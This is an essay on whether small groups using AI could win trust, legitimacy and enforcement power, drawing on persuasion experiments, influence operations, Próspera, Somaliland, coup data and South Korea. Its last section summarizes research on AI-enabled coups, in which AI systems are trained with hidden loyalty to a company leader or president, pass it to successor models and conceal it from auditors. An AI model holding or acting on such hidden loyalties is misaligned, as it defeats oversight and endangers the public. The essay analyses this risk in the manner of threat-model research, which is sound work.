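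A deposit can separate good groups from bad ones even when paperwork is free. Suppose a contract brings a profit of 20, a good group fails 5% of the time and a bad group fails half the time. If the client keeps a deposit of 50 whenever the group fails, the good group expects to lose 2.5 and still wants the contract. The bad group expects to lose 25 and stays away. An application fee wouldn't separate them because it costs both groups the same, although it would discourage sending out thousands of applications.

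The good group still has to find 50 in cash, or an insurer willing to promise it, and both sides need someone they trust to decide what counts as failure. Established organizations therefore have an advantage when clients rely on deposits, referrals and track records. That advantage is much smaller when clients rely on tests, so persuasive text that is easy to produce should hurt outsiders least in fields where clients can test the work before they commit.

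### Reputation as a bond

A good reputation works like a deposit that a firm has already paid and would lose by cheating. If a firm earns an extra 10 a year because customers trust its name, and the interest rate is 10%, the name is worth 10/0.1, or 100. Customers can therefore trust the firm in a deal where cheating would bring in 60, but not in one where it would bring in 500. A newcomer earns nothing extra from its name, so it has little to lose by cheating.

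The protection is weaker if cheating is hard to detect. If the firm has an even chance of getting caught, it expects to lose only 50, so it would take the 60. The protection is also weaker if the group won't last long. A group that plans to break up in three years has only about 25 at stake, the value today of three more payments of 10. Clients therefore have good reason to ask a five-person company where it will be in ten years.

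To build such a bond, a new firm usually has to sell good work at the price of mediocre work until customers notice the difference. Carl Shapiro, another economist, showed in 1983 that the higher price it charges later can be seen as the return on this early sacrifice. AI makes the sacrifice easier to afford, because a group with five salaries to pay can survive longer on low prices. But if the quality of the work takes years to become clear, AI doesn't make customers notice it any sooner.

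The value of a good name is hard to measure, because firms with good names usually also have better products. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one established dealer sell matched batches of old postcards, some under his usual identity and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established identity. For a dealer with sales of $50,000 a year, that would be an extra $4,050 a year, worth about $40,000 at 10% interest.

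Most newcomers could tolerate an 8.1% discount. But a buyer of postcards risks only a few dollars, and the new identities benefited from eBay's name and rules. The result is better evidence of how far a good platform can help strangers trade than of what a new bank would need. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues found that one or two negative ratings did not affect the prices new sellers got. Perhaps buyers already expected the worst from newcomers, so a newcomer had almost nothing to lose from a bad rating.

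### AI persuades without a reputation

However, a good deal of evidence shows that AI can change people's minds without any reputation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They shifted people's views by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted views by 5.9 points more than they did. AI was also nearly three times as effective at raising real donations.

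AI's main advantage in persuasion seems to be how much relevant material it can produce on demand. Coached experts did as well as an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments on belief in conspiracy theories, also supports this. An AI that had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less persuasive. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

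Readers also don't seem to care much whether a message was written by an AI or a person. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert. An AI may even be more persuasive when people know it is one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant talked to an AI, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince it.

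These results conflict less with the economics of reputation than they seem to. A reader can judge an argument about tax policy on the spot and loses nothing by changing their mind. Someone deciding whether to leave their savings with five strangers needs to know what the strangers will do next year, which no fact an AI could supply today can establish. The donation experiment comes closest to testing trust, since people gave up money. But they gave it within a study, and presumably trusted the researchers to pass it on.

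AI can replace a reputation fairly well when a group mostly needs people to accept an argument, as a campaign to change a law does. It works much less well when the group mostly needs people to rely on a promise, as a bank does.

### Is trust or attention the scarce thing?

An argument can't persuade people who never read it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second was an ordinary chatbot, and the third was ordinary until a single final conversation in which it openly tried to persuade the user. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

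The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, so it may have had few chances to argue. Either way, the result suggests that the open conversation worked because people sat through it, which few people would do outside a study. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), which summarizes a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

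These numbers suggest that a group approaching 8,000 people would win over roughly 15 of them, since 73 would agree to talk and the conversation would change the minds of 21% of those. Covert argument would win over about 80 of the 8,000, but only if all of them used the group's chatbot for eight weeks. At the same rate, a company with 100 million users could win over a million people. Covert persuasion therefore looks useful to insiders who already run a popular service, but of little use to outsiders.

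Campaign researchers have long distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested acceptance on 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for both steps. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up. A small group could save some money by using a chatbot, but it would still have to pay to reach most of its audience.

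*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuaded as well in the world as it does in studies, the effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can buy it. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar view but stresses how hard it is to know, partly because successful covert persuasion would leave few traces and many other things influence an election. The lack of visible cases is some evidence against a large effect but almost none against a small one.

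Experiments with paid participants are good evidence of what happens once people listen, because researchers randomly assign what each person hears, but they can't show whether those people would have listened unpaid. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most of this research measures attitudes after enforced exposure, not whether people find such outreach acceptable. The payment buys participants' attention, and the university running the study probably makes them trust the conversation more. An outsider group would have to secure both attention and trust itself.

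### Borrowing other people's credibility

One way to get a reputation and signals of trust is to take them from people who already have them. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned the accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators had set up a Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. They apparently controlled it through an invented person and recruited local staff, who seem not to have known whom they were working for.

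The operators had ChatGPT, but much of what the center published was original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT for other things, such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. Plausibly, the operators could produce any amount of text themselves and hired people to make the center look real.

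A separate Iranian campaign used the credibility of news outlets. It invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Its AI-written social media comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that false stories in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

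Earlier cases fit this pattern. In a 2024 report carried by LAist, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helps such operations produce more text and better translations but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting that text in front of people in a credible way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a different kind of fraud, in which fake job applicants generated their résumés with AI but recruited people in North America to run laptops for them. The applicants still relied on other people to provide an address and answer the door.

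OpenAI caught all of these operations, and more careful ones may work differently. The operators' reports of success are also suspect, because they wrote them for their bosses. And a campaign that can pay a staff of researchers is not a typical small group. But the cases do show that people with good AI and a motive to avoid hiring still found it worthwhile to hire.

Honest groups also borrow credibility by recruiting a respected board member or working through a known partner. This can be quick, but the board member or partner can withdraw their support, and probably will if the group embarrasses them.

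### Can verification technology build trust faster?

A group could also try to need less trust. The British research agency ARIA is funding work on this. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents that cheaply find partners, negotiate and check agreements on people's behalf.

Some of the tools already exist. A digital signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. A group can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its bank balance is above $1 million without revealing the balance. An escrow service holds a payment until both sides agree the work is finished or software confirms that it passes a test.

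Escrow and frequent checks can let clients trust a group with a small reputation to do large jobs. Suppose a client pays $1 million upfront for work. The group could take the money and disappear, so it would need a reputation worth about $1 million to be trustworthy. If they split the work into ten $100,000 parts and the client pays for each part only after checking the previous one, the client never risks more than $100,000, and a tenth of the reputation is enough. Freelancer.com already lets employers pay in stages like this. AI should make the checking much cheaper, at least for work such as software.

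The method fails when the work can't be divided or checked along the way. A shipping line has little use for half a quay, and a depositor can't inspect a bank's loans each week. Learning how a loan or a drug turned out also takes time, no matter how good the reporting software is.

Proofs about the present are also limited because they need a trusted issuer. People believe a signed bank statement because they trust the bank, and a signed diploma because they trust the university. Established organizations would therefore issue most of the proofs, though a new group could gain trust sooner if its members had worked for such organizations and brought their records with them.

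The Social Research Center would have passed many checks. Its employees could have proved they were human, and much of its research was original. Checking who controlled and paid for it might have exposed it, but only if its readers had thought to ask.

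## Case histories and experiments: how new authorities win or fail to win recognition

A group can earn people's trust and still have no right to give them orders. Millions of people trust a navigation app to choose their route, but they would object if the company that makes it started setting speed limits. Popularity doesn't give a group that right either, since a singer with 100 million fans can't tax them. People can also regard a tax office as legitimate without liking or trusting it.

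Max Weber described three grounds for legitimacy: long custom, a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, and rules made by an accepted procedure. A new group has no custom behind it and probably no extraordinary leader, so it usually needs a procedure, such as an election or a charter from an existing state. In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished between support for an organization based on self-interest, on moral approval, and on people taking it for granted. Good service can win self-interested support within months, but people take much longer to stop asking whether the organization should exist.

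### Why people help enforce a rule

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) explain legitimacy partly by what people expect from each other. Their model has one seller, two buyers and no police. Suppose the seller charges each buyer 100 per period and an honest delivery costs 55, so cheating one buyer saves 55. If only that buyer stays away next period, the seller loses a profit of 45, worth 40.5 today if the seller discounts next period's money by 10%. That is less than the 55 saved, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the loss is worth 81 today, which is more than the seller saves by cheating.

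A buyer who boycotts gives up one purchase, so neither buyer wants to boycott alone. The buyers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. They need a common source of judgments, such as a court, a guild or the village elders, and each has to know that the other follows it. A group that can publish a rule by itself still can't create this mutual expectation alone.

The rule also has to serve each buyer well enough. Suppose the good is worth 150 to a buyer and the seller cheats a fifth of the time. An average purchase is then worth 20 to the buyer (0.8 × 150 − 100), so a buyer who joins a boycott gives up 20. A rule that stopped all cheating would be worth 30 per period, or 270 today if it lasted forever. The buyer would then gain from supporting a rule that stopped only a tenth of what they regard as cheating. But if the buyer expects the protection to last just one period, it is worth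 at most 27, and the rule must stop about three-quarters of the cheating. A new authority that people expect to collapse therefore has to please them far more than an old one does.

Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the source of judgments should be public, clear, consistent, stable, impartial, and open to evidence and argument. AI could help a small group with much of this by finding contradictions in a legal code, explaining the code to anyone who asks, and giving reasons for every ruling. But stability takes time to demonstrate, and a group that controls the AI judge will struggle to convince people that the judge is impartial.

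*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) points out that, in an earlier version of the model, the rule needn't protect a buyer who is a peasant if the two other buyers, both members of an elite, can deter the seller by themselves. Only people whose help is essential to enforcement have to find the rule acceptable. If machines could do the enforcing, that might be very few people.

Real communities such as medieval merchant guilds and Gold Rush California have kept order in roughly this way without a central enforcer. The model is much simpler than any of these communities, and nobody has measured how closely a new authority's rules must match people's own views.

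### Does it matter who chose the rule?

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) tested whether people follow a rule more when they have voted for it. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four, whose members played a game in changing pairs. Both players got 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 60. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to impose a fine that would cut the 60 to 48. A computer then chose at random whether to follow the vote or ignore it and decide by chance whether to impose the fine.

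Even with the fine, cooperating was worthwhile only for a player who was at least 94% sure that the other would cooperate too. The rule's effect therefore depended on what players expected of each other, much as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

| Student's own vote | Cooperated when the vote brought in the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
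| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

These are the shares in the first round after the vote. Comparing students who cast the same vote matters because groups that choose a fine may contain more cooperative people. The vote made supporters follow the rule more but at first did not win over opponents. Opponents cooperated more for several later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but this effect faded.

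All the students voted, including those whose vote the computer ignored, so the difference came from whether the vote counted. A group that consults people but keeps the right to overrule them might therefore get little of the benefit. Letting the vote decide would mean giving up some of the power the group wanted.

The effect may not be general. *The Democracy Effect*, by Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, confirmed it in the original data with a different method, but found no such effect in a new experiment where people's pay didn't depend on how hard others worked. Perhaps voting mainly helps when people have to rely on each other. Results from students facing a 12-point fine also may not apply to taxes in a province.

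Experiments on AI decisions also suggest that procedure matters. In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. People tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more say. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman studied companies' automated decisions and found that people saw the decisions as more legitimate when the outcomes were good. A right to appeal helped when the outcome was bad, but notices and impact assessments generally didn't help.

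A small group with AI resembles an unelected panel of experts more than a politician with a new tool. Eri Bertsou's research on European voters found that many want independent experts to design and carry out policies but are less keen for them to make the final decision. That leaves a fairly large role for a capable group, as long as someone with a mandate approves its policies. But participants in these studies react to an imagined decision, usually within a system they already accept, so the results are weak evidence of whether anyone would obey a new authority.

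### Próspera: a charter that the next government withdrew

Case histories show what happens when people have to decide whether to accept a new authority. The three below are unusual, so they are no basis for estimating how often new authorities win recognition.

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. An American company started it in 2017 under a 2013 law that let special zones set many of their own rules and taxes and establish their own courts. Its investors included a fund backed by Peter Thiel, and the company says it has invested more than $100 million. Businesses there could choose which country's regulations to follow, and retired American judges were available to settle disputes. Few outsider groups have had so much money and legal authority at once.

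Próspera had much less consent from Hondurans. The Supreme Court had struck down an earlier version of the zones in 2012, and Congress removed four of the judges soon afterwards and then passed the new law. The company appoints four of Próspera's nine council members and decisions need six votes, so the five elected members can't pass anything without the vote of at least one company appointee. People in the neighboring village of Crawfish Rock feared losing their land. Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones and won the presidency in 2021. Congress repealed the law unanimously in April 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional from the beginning.

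The charter had depended on a friendly congressional majority and a friendly court, the people whose help was essential in Hadfield and Weingast's terms. An election replaced enough of them to end the arrangement.

In December 2022 the company brought a claim under a trade treaty at ICSID, the World Bank's court for investment disputes. The claim is for about $10.7 billion, roughly 100 times what the company says it invested and nearly 30% of Honduras's annual GDP. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but pending cases continued. It rejoined on August 16, 2026, hoping to attract foreign investors, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

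The return hasn't restored the zones, which remain legally void according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026). Próspera still operates, however, and El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) describes it as tightening its hold on its territory while the arbitration proceeds.

Winning the arbitration wouldn't give the company back its right to govern. Under the treaty, a tribunal can award money or the return of property, and Honduras could pay instead of returning the property. The claim does give the company a lot of bargaining power, since a poor country might prefer a compromise to risking a bill that size. A small group with good lawyers, and now with AI to help them, can make it expensive for a state to withdraw permission, but the group can't stop the state from doing so.

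### Somaliland: institutions without recognition

Somaliland has nearly the opposite problem. The territory, which has several million people, declared independence from Somalia in 1991, after the central government collapsed. It has run its own government, held competitive elections and built its own security forces (Saxafi Media, *Somaliland*, 2026). It also has its own currency, and in 2024 an incumbent president lost an election and handed over power peacefully. A small group could not build nearly this much, so Somaliland is a hard test of the idea that an authority only needs to work well to win recognition.

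For more than 34 years, no member of the United Nations recognized Somaliland. *Anticipation Deficit* (Idaan, 2026) reports that Israel became the first on December 26, 2025, and that the two have since exchanged ambassadors. A single recognition can be fragile. *Israel Vote Clouds Somaliland Recognition* (Ncube, 2026) reports fears in Somaliland that Israel might reverse the decision after its October 27 election, though unnamed Israeli figures said it would not. In late November the United States reaffirmed that it considers Somaliland part of Somalia, according to *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (Garowe Online, 2026).

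Somaliland's control of its territory is also less complete than its supporters suggest. In 2023 it lost the eastern town of Las Anod to local forces that rejected its right to govern them and wanted to stay in Somalia. Black Agenda Report's *Somaliland and Sovereignty in the Horn and the Red Sea Region* (2026), which opposes Somaliland's independence, treats that defeat as a victory for Somali unity.

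Without wider recognition, Somaliland can't join the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund and borrow from them, and few countries accept its passport. Still, in 2016 the Dubai company DP World agreed to invest up to $442 million in the port of Berbera. The company needed an authority that controlled the harbor and would keep its side of the deal, but it didn't need that authority to belong to the UN. Each bank, company and government decides for itself how much recognition to require, and some need only a working local administration.

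### Who decides what counts as a state?

International lawyers have two main theories of statehood. In the declaratory theory, a state exists once it meets certain conditions, and recognition merely acknowledges the fact. The usual conditions, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. In the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognize it. Somaliland has a good case for statehood under the declaratory theory but a very weak one under the constitutive theory.

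In *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, the political scientist Bridget Coggins (2017) uses data on secessionist movements since 1931 to test what drives recognition. She finds that when the strongest states agree, they decide the outcome, whether for or against recognition. Local politics decides it only when they disagree. Strong states care about their own interests, such as whether the new state would weaken a rival or encourage separatists at home. Many successful movements won recognition without ever having controlled all their territory, so a group can need less control than the declaratory theory suggests, but much more help from abroad.

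The success rate of independence movements is uncertain. Coggins writes that about two-thirds of those who demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually got it. InsideSources, using Coggins's dataset, counts only 56 successes among 259 movements by 2000, or 22%. Different definitions of a demand or a success may explain this large gap. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of a small group's chances, because most of these movements had a whole population behind them, and in most successful cases the state they were leaving eventually agreed.

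Coggins also finds that recognition is more likely for a territory that already exists as an administrative unit, because its borders are drawn. Somaliland, a former British protectorate, has this advantage over a community that begins online.

### Praxis: members without territory

In a 2022 book, the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposed the "network state", an online community that buys land in several places and eventually wins recognition from existing states. Praxis is one of the best-known projects of this kind. Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan founded it in 2019 to build a new city, and it has attracted thousands of members, prominent technology investors and a lot of publicity.

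In October 2024 Praxis announced financing of $525 million, most of it available only if the project reached certain milestones. The next month Brown described a trip to Greenland to try to buy it. Greenland has its own elected government, which has repeatedly said the island is not for sale. In 2025 Praxis also proposed a city for defense companies near Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, where it would be subject to state and federal law. By the end of that year Praxis still governed no territory.

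Praxis lacked a government willing to share authority. Buying land wouldn't have solved this, because a landowner in Greenland or California doesn't make the law. AI could design the city and draft its constitution, but Praxis has never obviously lacked plans. Even after a government agrees to share authority, the arrangement can be insecure, as Próspera shows. Online members can also leave easily, so their membership is weaker evidence of consent than residents' willingness to pay taxes and obey court orders they dislike.

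### Can success create legitimacy afterwards?

A determined group might act first and seek legitimacy later. Many accepted governments began as rebellions, and people tend to accept what already works. Hadfield and Weingast's model allows for this, because in it people have more reason to follow a rule when they see others following it.

Companies have sometimes won legal recognition after starting without it. Uber and similar companies began offering rides in California without the usual taxi permits, and the state's regulator ordered them to stop in 2012. The next year it created a new legal category for them. By then they had riders and drivers who would have resented a ban, and only one regulator had to change its mind. A small group with AI could probably copy this strategy where customers benefit quickly and the authorities are slow to react.

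It seems to work less well for governments. Somaliland had to wait more than 34 years for one recognition. The Taliban had far more complete control of Afghanistan after August 2021, but the first formal recognition, from Russia, took almost four years. Both could wait because they had territory, revenue and armed forces. Five people with a few months of savings are in a much weaker position, and AI doesn't change how long a foreign government can afford to ignore them. (Keeping control in the meantime also depends on enforcement, which comes next.)

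Insiders can often avoid the problem of winning recognition. A faction that takes over a ministry sends orders on the same letterhead as before, and the people who receive them may never ask whether the sender has the right to decide. The faction inherits the ministry's legitimacy, though it can lose this if people learn about the takeover.

### Could AI win people's consent?

A group with excellent AI might win consent by governing well. It could issue permits in minutes, answer every complaint and publish the reasons for each decision. Martin and Waldman's results suggest that good outcomes and a right to appeal would help. Good governance may be enough for a homeowners' association or a business district, where people mainly want services and can move away.

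Larger authorities have to make decisions that leave someone worse off, such as where to put a landfill or whose taxes to raise. The people who lose need a reason to accept the result, and efficiency is a weak one if they think the group had no right to decide. An existing government can also use the same AI. If its permit office becomes nearly as fast as the new group's, the group loses its main attraction and the government keeps its mandate.

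AI could also try to persuade people that the group ought to rule, and experiments show that it is very good at changing minds once people listen. But private persuasion doesn't easily produce the mutual expectation in Hadfield and Weingast's model. A chatbot could convince 10,000 people separately without any of them knowing that the others agree. Each might still expect to be alone in obeying the new authority and so keep obeying the old one. An election, a mass meeting or a public oath is harder to arrange, but everyone who takes part can see who else did.

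Coggins notes that secessionists sometimes persuade foreign governments, and AI could help a group work out which governments would gain from recognizing it and what to offer them. Somaliland can offer a port on a major shipping route near the Red Sea. A group without territory would need to offer something else that a government wants badly enough to risk a quarrel with its neighbors.

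## Records of coups and enforcement: who makes decisions stick

Suppose a borrower stops paying the two California lenders, who sue and win a $10,000 judgment. The judgment alone doesn't bring in any money, so the lenders have to get an order against the borrower's wages, which the employer then deducts and passes on. California limits the deduction to about $76 a week for someone who earns $1,000 a week after taxes, based on the 2026 state minimum wage. Even if AI drafted the papers quickly, the lenders would wait about two and a half years to collect the full $10,000, not counting interest.

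The employer obeys the order because a court can make it pay if it doesn't. A title to land has value because a registry records who owns the land and officers will remove anyone who occupies it unlawfully. The lenders have no means of coercion and hardly need any, because the state enforces valid claims for a modest fee.

Enforcement is a more serious bottleneck where courts are slow. In 2020 the World Bank estimated that enforcing a simple commercial contract took about 590 days in rich countries and 1,100 in South Asia. These figures are rough, as the Bank later ended the series after finding irregularities in some countries' data. Enforcement is also a bottleneck for a group that wants something the law doesn't give it.

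### Private enforcement

Groups can enforce some decisions privately instead of going to court. An escrow service can return a payment because it already holds the money, and an online marketplace can ban a dishonest seller because it controls the listings. The arbitrators who settle disputes over web addresses can have an address transferred, but they can't award damages. If the seller has already withdrawn the money, the marketplace has to go to court to recover it.

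Smart contracts, programs that automatically move tokens on a blockchain, have the same limit. A smart contract could record that a tenant has lost the right to an apartment, but someone would still have to make the tenant leave. AI could judge private disputes very cheaply, but its rulings would bind people only to the extent that someone already held their money or controlled something they needed.

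Even control over tokens depends on other people. In 2016 The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract, raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. That June, someone used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The code kept the thief from spending the ether for several weeks, and in that time developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that returned the money to the investors.

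The developers couldn't impose the new version. Everyone who ran one of the network's computers decided whether to install it, and exchanges decided which version to trade. Most switched in July 2016. A minority thought nobody should rewrite the record and kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the thief still had the tokens. Users and exchanges had good reason to pick the version they expected most others to pick, and soldiers face a similar choice during a coup.

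### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced the most widely used dataset of coups. It defines a coup as an open and illegal attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The dataset has 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Only 2.6% of the attempts were in Europe.

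The success rate has hardly changed since. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that the updated dataset had 245 successes by 2024. The 491 attempts took place over more than 12,000 country-years, or roughly one attempt per country every 25 years.

A success rate of one half probably overstates a typical faction's chances. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that plotters risk prison, exile or death if they fail, so they try only when they have some assurance of success. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate dataset that runs to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never got as far as an attempt. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them, and counting undiscovered plots would lower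 it further.

These figures provide almost no information about outsiders' chances. Powell and Thyne's definition covers only people who are already inside the state, so five outsiders with excellent AI would appear in the data only if they recruited an insider such as a general. Holding power for seven days is also a low bar for success. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ruled.

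### Why soldiers follow the expected winner

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game. Most soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues, and all want to be on the winning side. Each soldier therefore tries to guess what the others will do, and these guesses can matter more than which side the soldiers prefer.

Suppose being on the winning side is worth 10 to an officer, and supporting the government, which he prefers, is worth another 2 whether or not it wins. If the coup succeeds with probability p, joining it is worth 10p and opposing it is worth 10(1 − p) + 2, so he joins if p is above 60%. An officer who prefers the plotters by the same amount joins if p is above 40%. Despite their different preferences, both will join if everyone thinks the coup has a 70% chance, and both will stay loyal if everyone thinks it has a 30%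 chance.

Davidson's interviewer asked how a third of an army could beat the other two-thirds. Davidson answered that it couldn't if the two-thirds all knew they were on the same side. But if they are unsure of each other, and everyone seems to accept the new leader, each has a reason to stay quiet. A tenth of the army could then be enough, provided the rest do nothing.

Singh draws on interviews about coups in Ghana and on a worldwide dataset, in which attempts by senior officers succeeded much more often than attempts by junior ones. That fits the theory, since soldiers are more likely to believe that others will follow a general. But generals also command more troops, so greater strength could be a simpler explanation.

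AI could help plotters write a convincing announcement, but the government can also use it to write a convincing denial. For either to work, soldiers have to believe that their colleagues believe it. Someone who already holds high office has a large advantage in creating that belief.

### South Korea: when people don't cooperate

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, but his office wasn't enough to make the decision stick. Heavily armed soldiers and police blocked the National Assembly, but lawmakers got through and voted to repeal martial law within hours (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Political scientists call this kind of attempt a self-coup or executive coup. It falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup because Yoon was trying to extend his own power rather than remove a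 sitting executive.

Yoon was the commander-in-chief, and his defense minister supported him, but many of their subordinates did less than he wanted. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denies giving it. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick repeal of martial law to resistance from citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties only passively.

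Yoon's security service blocked investigators who came to arrest him in January 2025, but most of the guards stood aside when the investigators returned less than two weeks later.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. He has appealed, and the ruling is due on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for bypassing Cabinet members and falsifying the martial law proclamation.

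On December 4 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). It also sentenced his defense minister to 23 years and the former head of military counterintelligence to 10.

Even if AI had prepared flawless paperwork for Yoon, it could not have made the soldiers more willing to carry out his orders. One case can't show how reliably soldiers will refuse, though. In 1992 Peru's army supported President Alberto Fujimori when he closed Congress, and he stayed in power for another eight years.

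Long prison sentences after a failed coup may make officers more likely to refuse to join the next one. If the officer in the earlier example stood to lose another 10 by joining a coup that failed, the officer would join only if the chance of success were at least 73%, up from 60%. Prison would not deter a machine, although it might deter the person who gives it orders.

### If machines replace the soldiers

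*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI could remove this obstacle. Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the report. The argument has three premises.

The first is that AI will be able to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, such as soldiers and civil servants. The report is about AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks like weapons development and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Neither existed when the report came out, though it says AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. A plotter might not need to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

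The second premise is that developers can make AI systems loyal to one person or a small group. This could happen openly, if a president insisted that military AI obey the commander-in-chief and the developers didn't settle what it should do when an order is illegal. It could also happen secretly, if the head of an AI company had its systems trained to serve a hidden purpose and those systems passed that purpose on to the next generation.

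The third premise is that only a few people will have access to the strongest systems. Training costs are rising, governments may merge the leading projects into one, and companies already use new models for months before releasing them. If everyone had equally good AI, people could use it to stop each other.

A plot wouldn't need all three premises. Davidson thinks a president with an openly loyal robot army could do without exclusive access to the best AI. He is less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own, and expects a leader to use it mainly to get loyal systems into the military and government. The second premise therefore seems the most important. An automated army that reliably refused illegal orders would help a plotter even less than Yoon's soldiers did.

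These premises explain why Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt such a coup. A head of state has an army to automate and some legal authority over whom it obeys. Senior officers influence how the military uses AI. Company leaders control how the models are trained and get access to them first. A group of outsiders has no army or ministry to automate, can't decide whom other people's machines obey, and uses the same models as its opponents.

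Davidson thinks presidents and company leaders face different difficulties. A company leader has exclusive access to the AI by default but has to hide its loyalty from employees and auditors, perhaps for years. A president can demand loyalty in public and claim that the law requires it.

### Objections and replies

Some people doubt that a military would buy weapons that could turn on its own government, because armed forces test what they buy and already worry about foreign spies. Davidson knows of no weapons maker that has used its own products to stage a coup. He says this is because soldiers have to operate the weapons and several rival companies make them. AI could weaken both safeguards if the weapons operate themselves and one company's AI designs most of them. Forethought adds that governments may rush in a crisis, and that a hidden loyalty could enter a system long before the military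 tests it.

Davidson accepts that secretly controlling an automated military may be too hard for a company in practice. The military would probably contain hundreds of AI systems controlling different equipment, and the company would have to keep secret control of enough of them while other people checked the designs. He thinks it may be impossible to know in advance whether the plan would work. This is a good reason to worry more about AI systems that are openly loyal to a president than about ones that are secretly loyal to a company.

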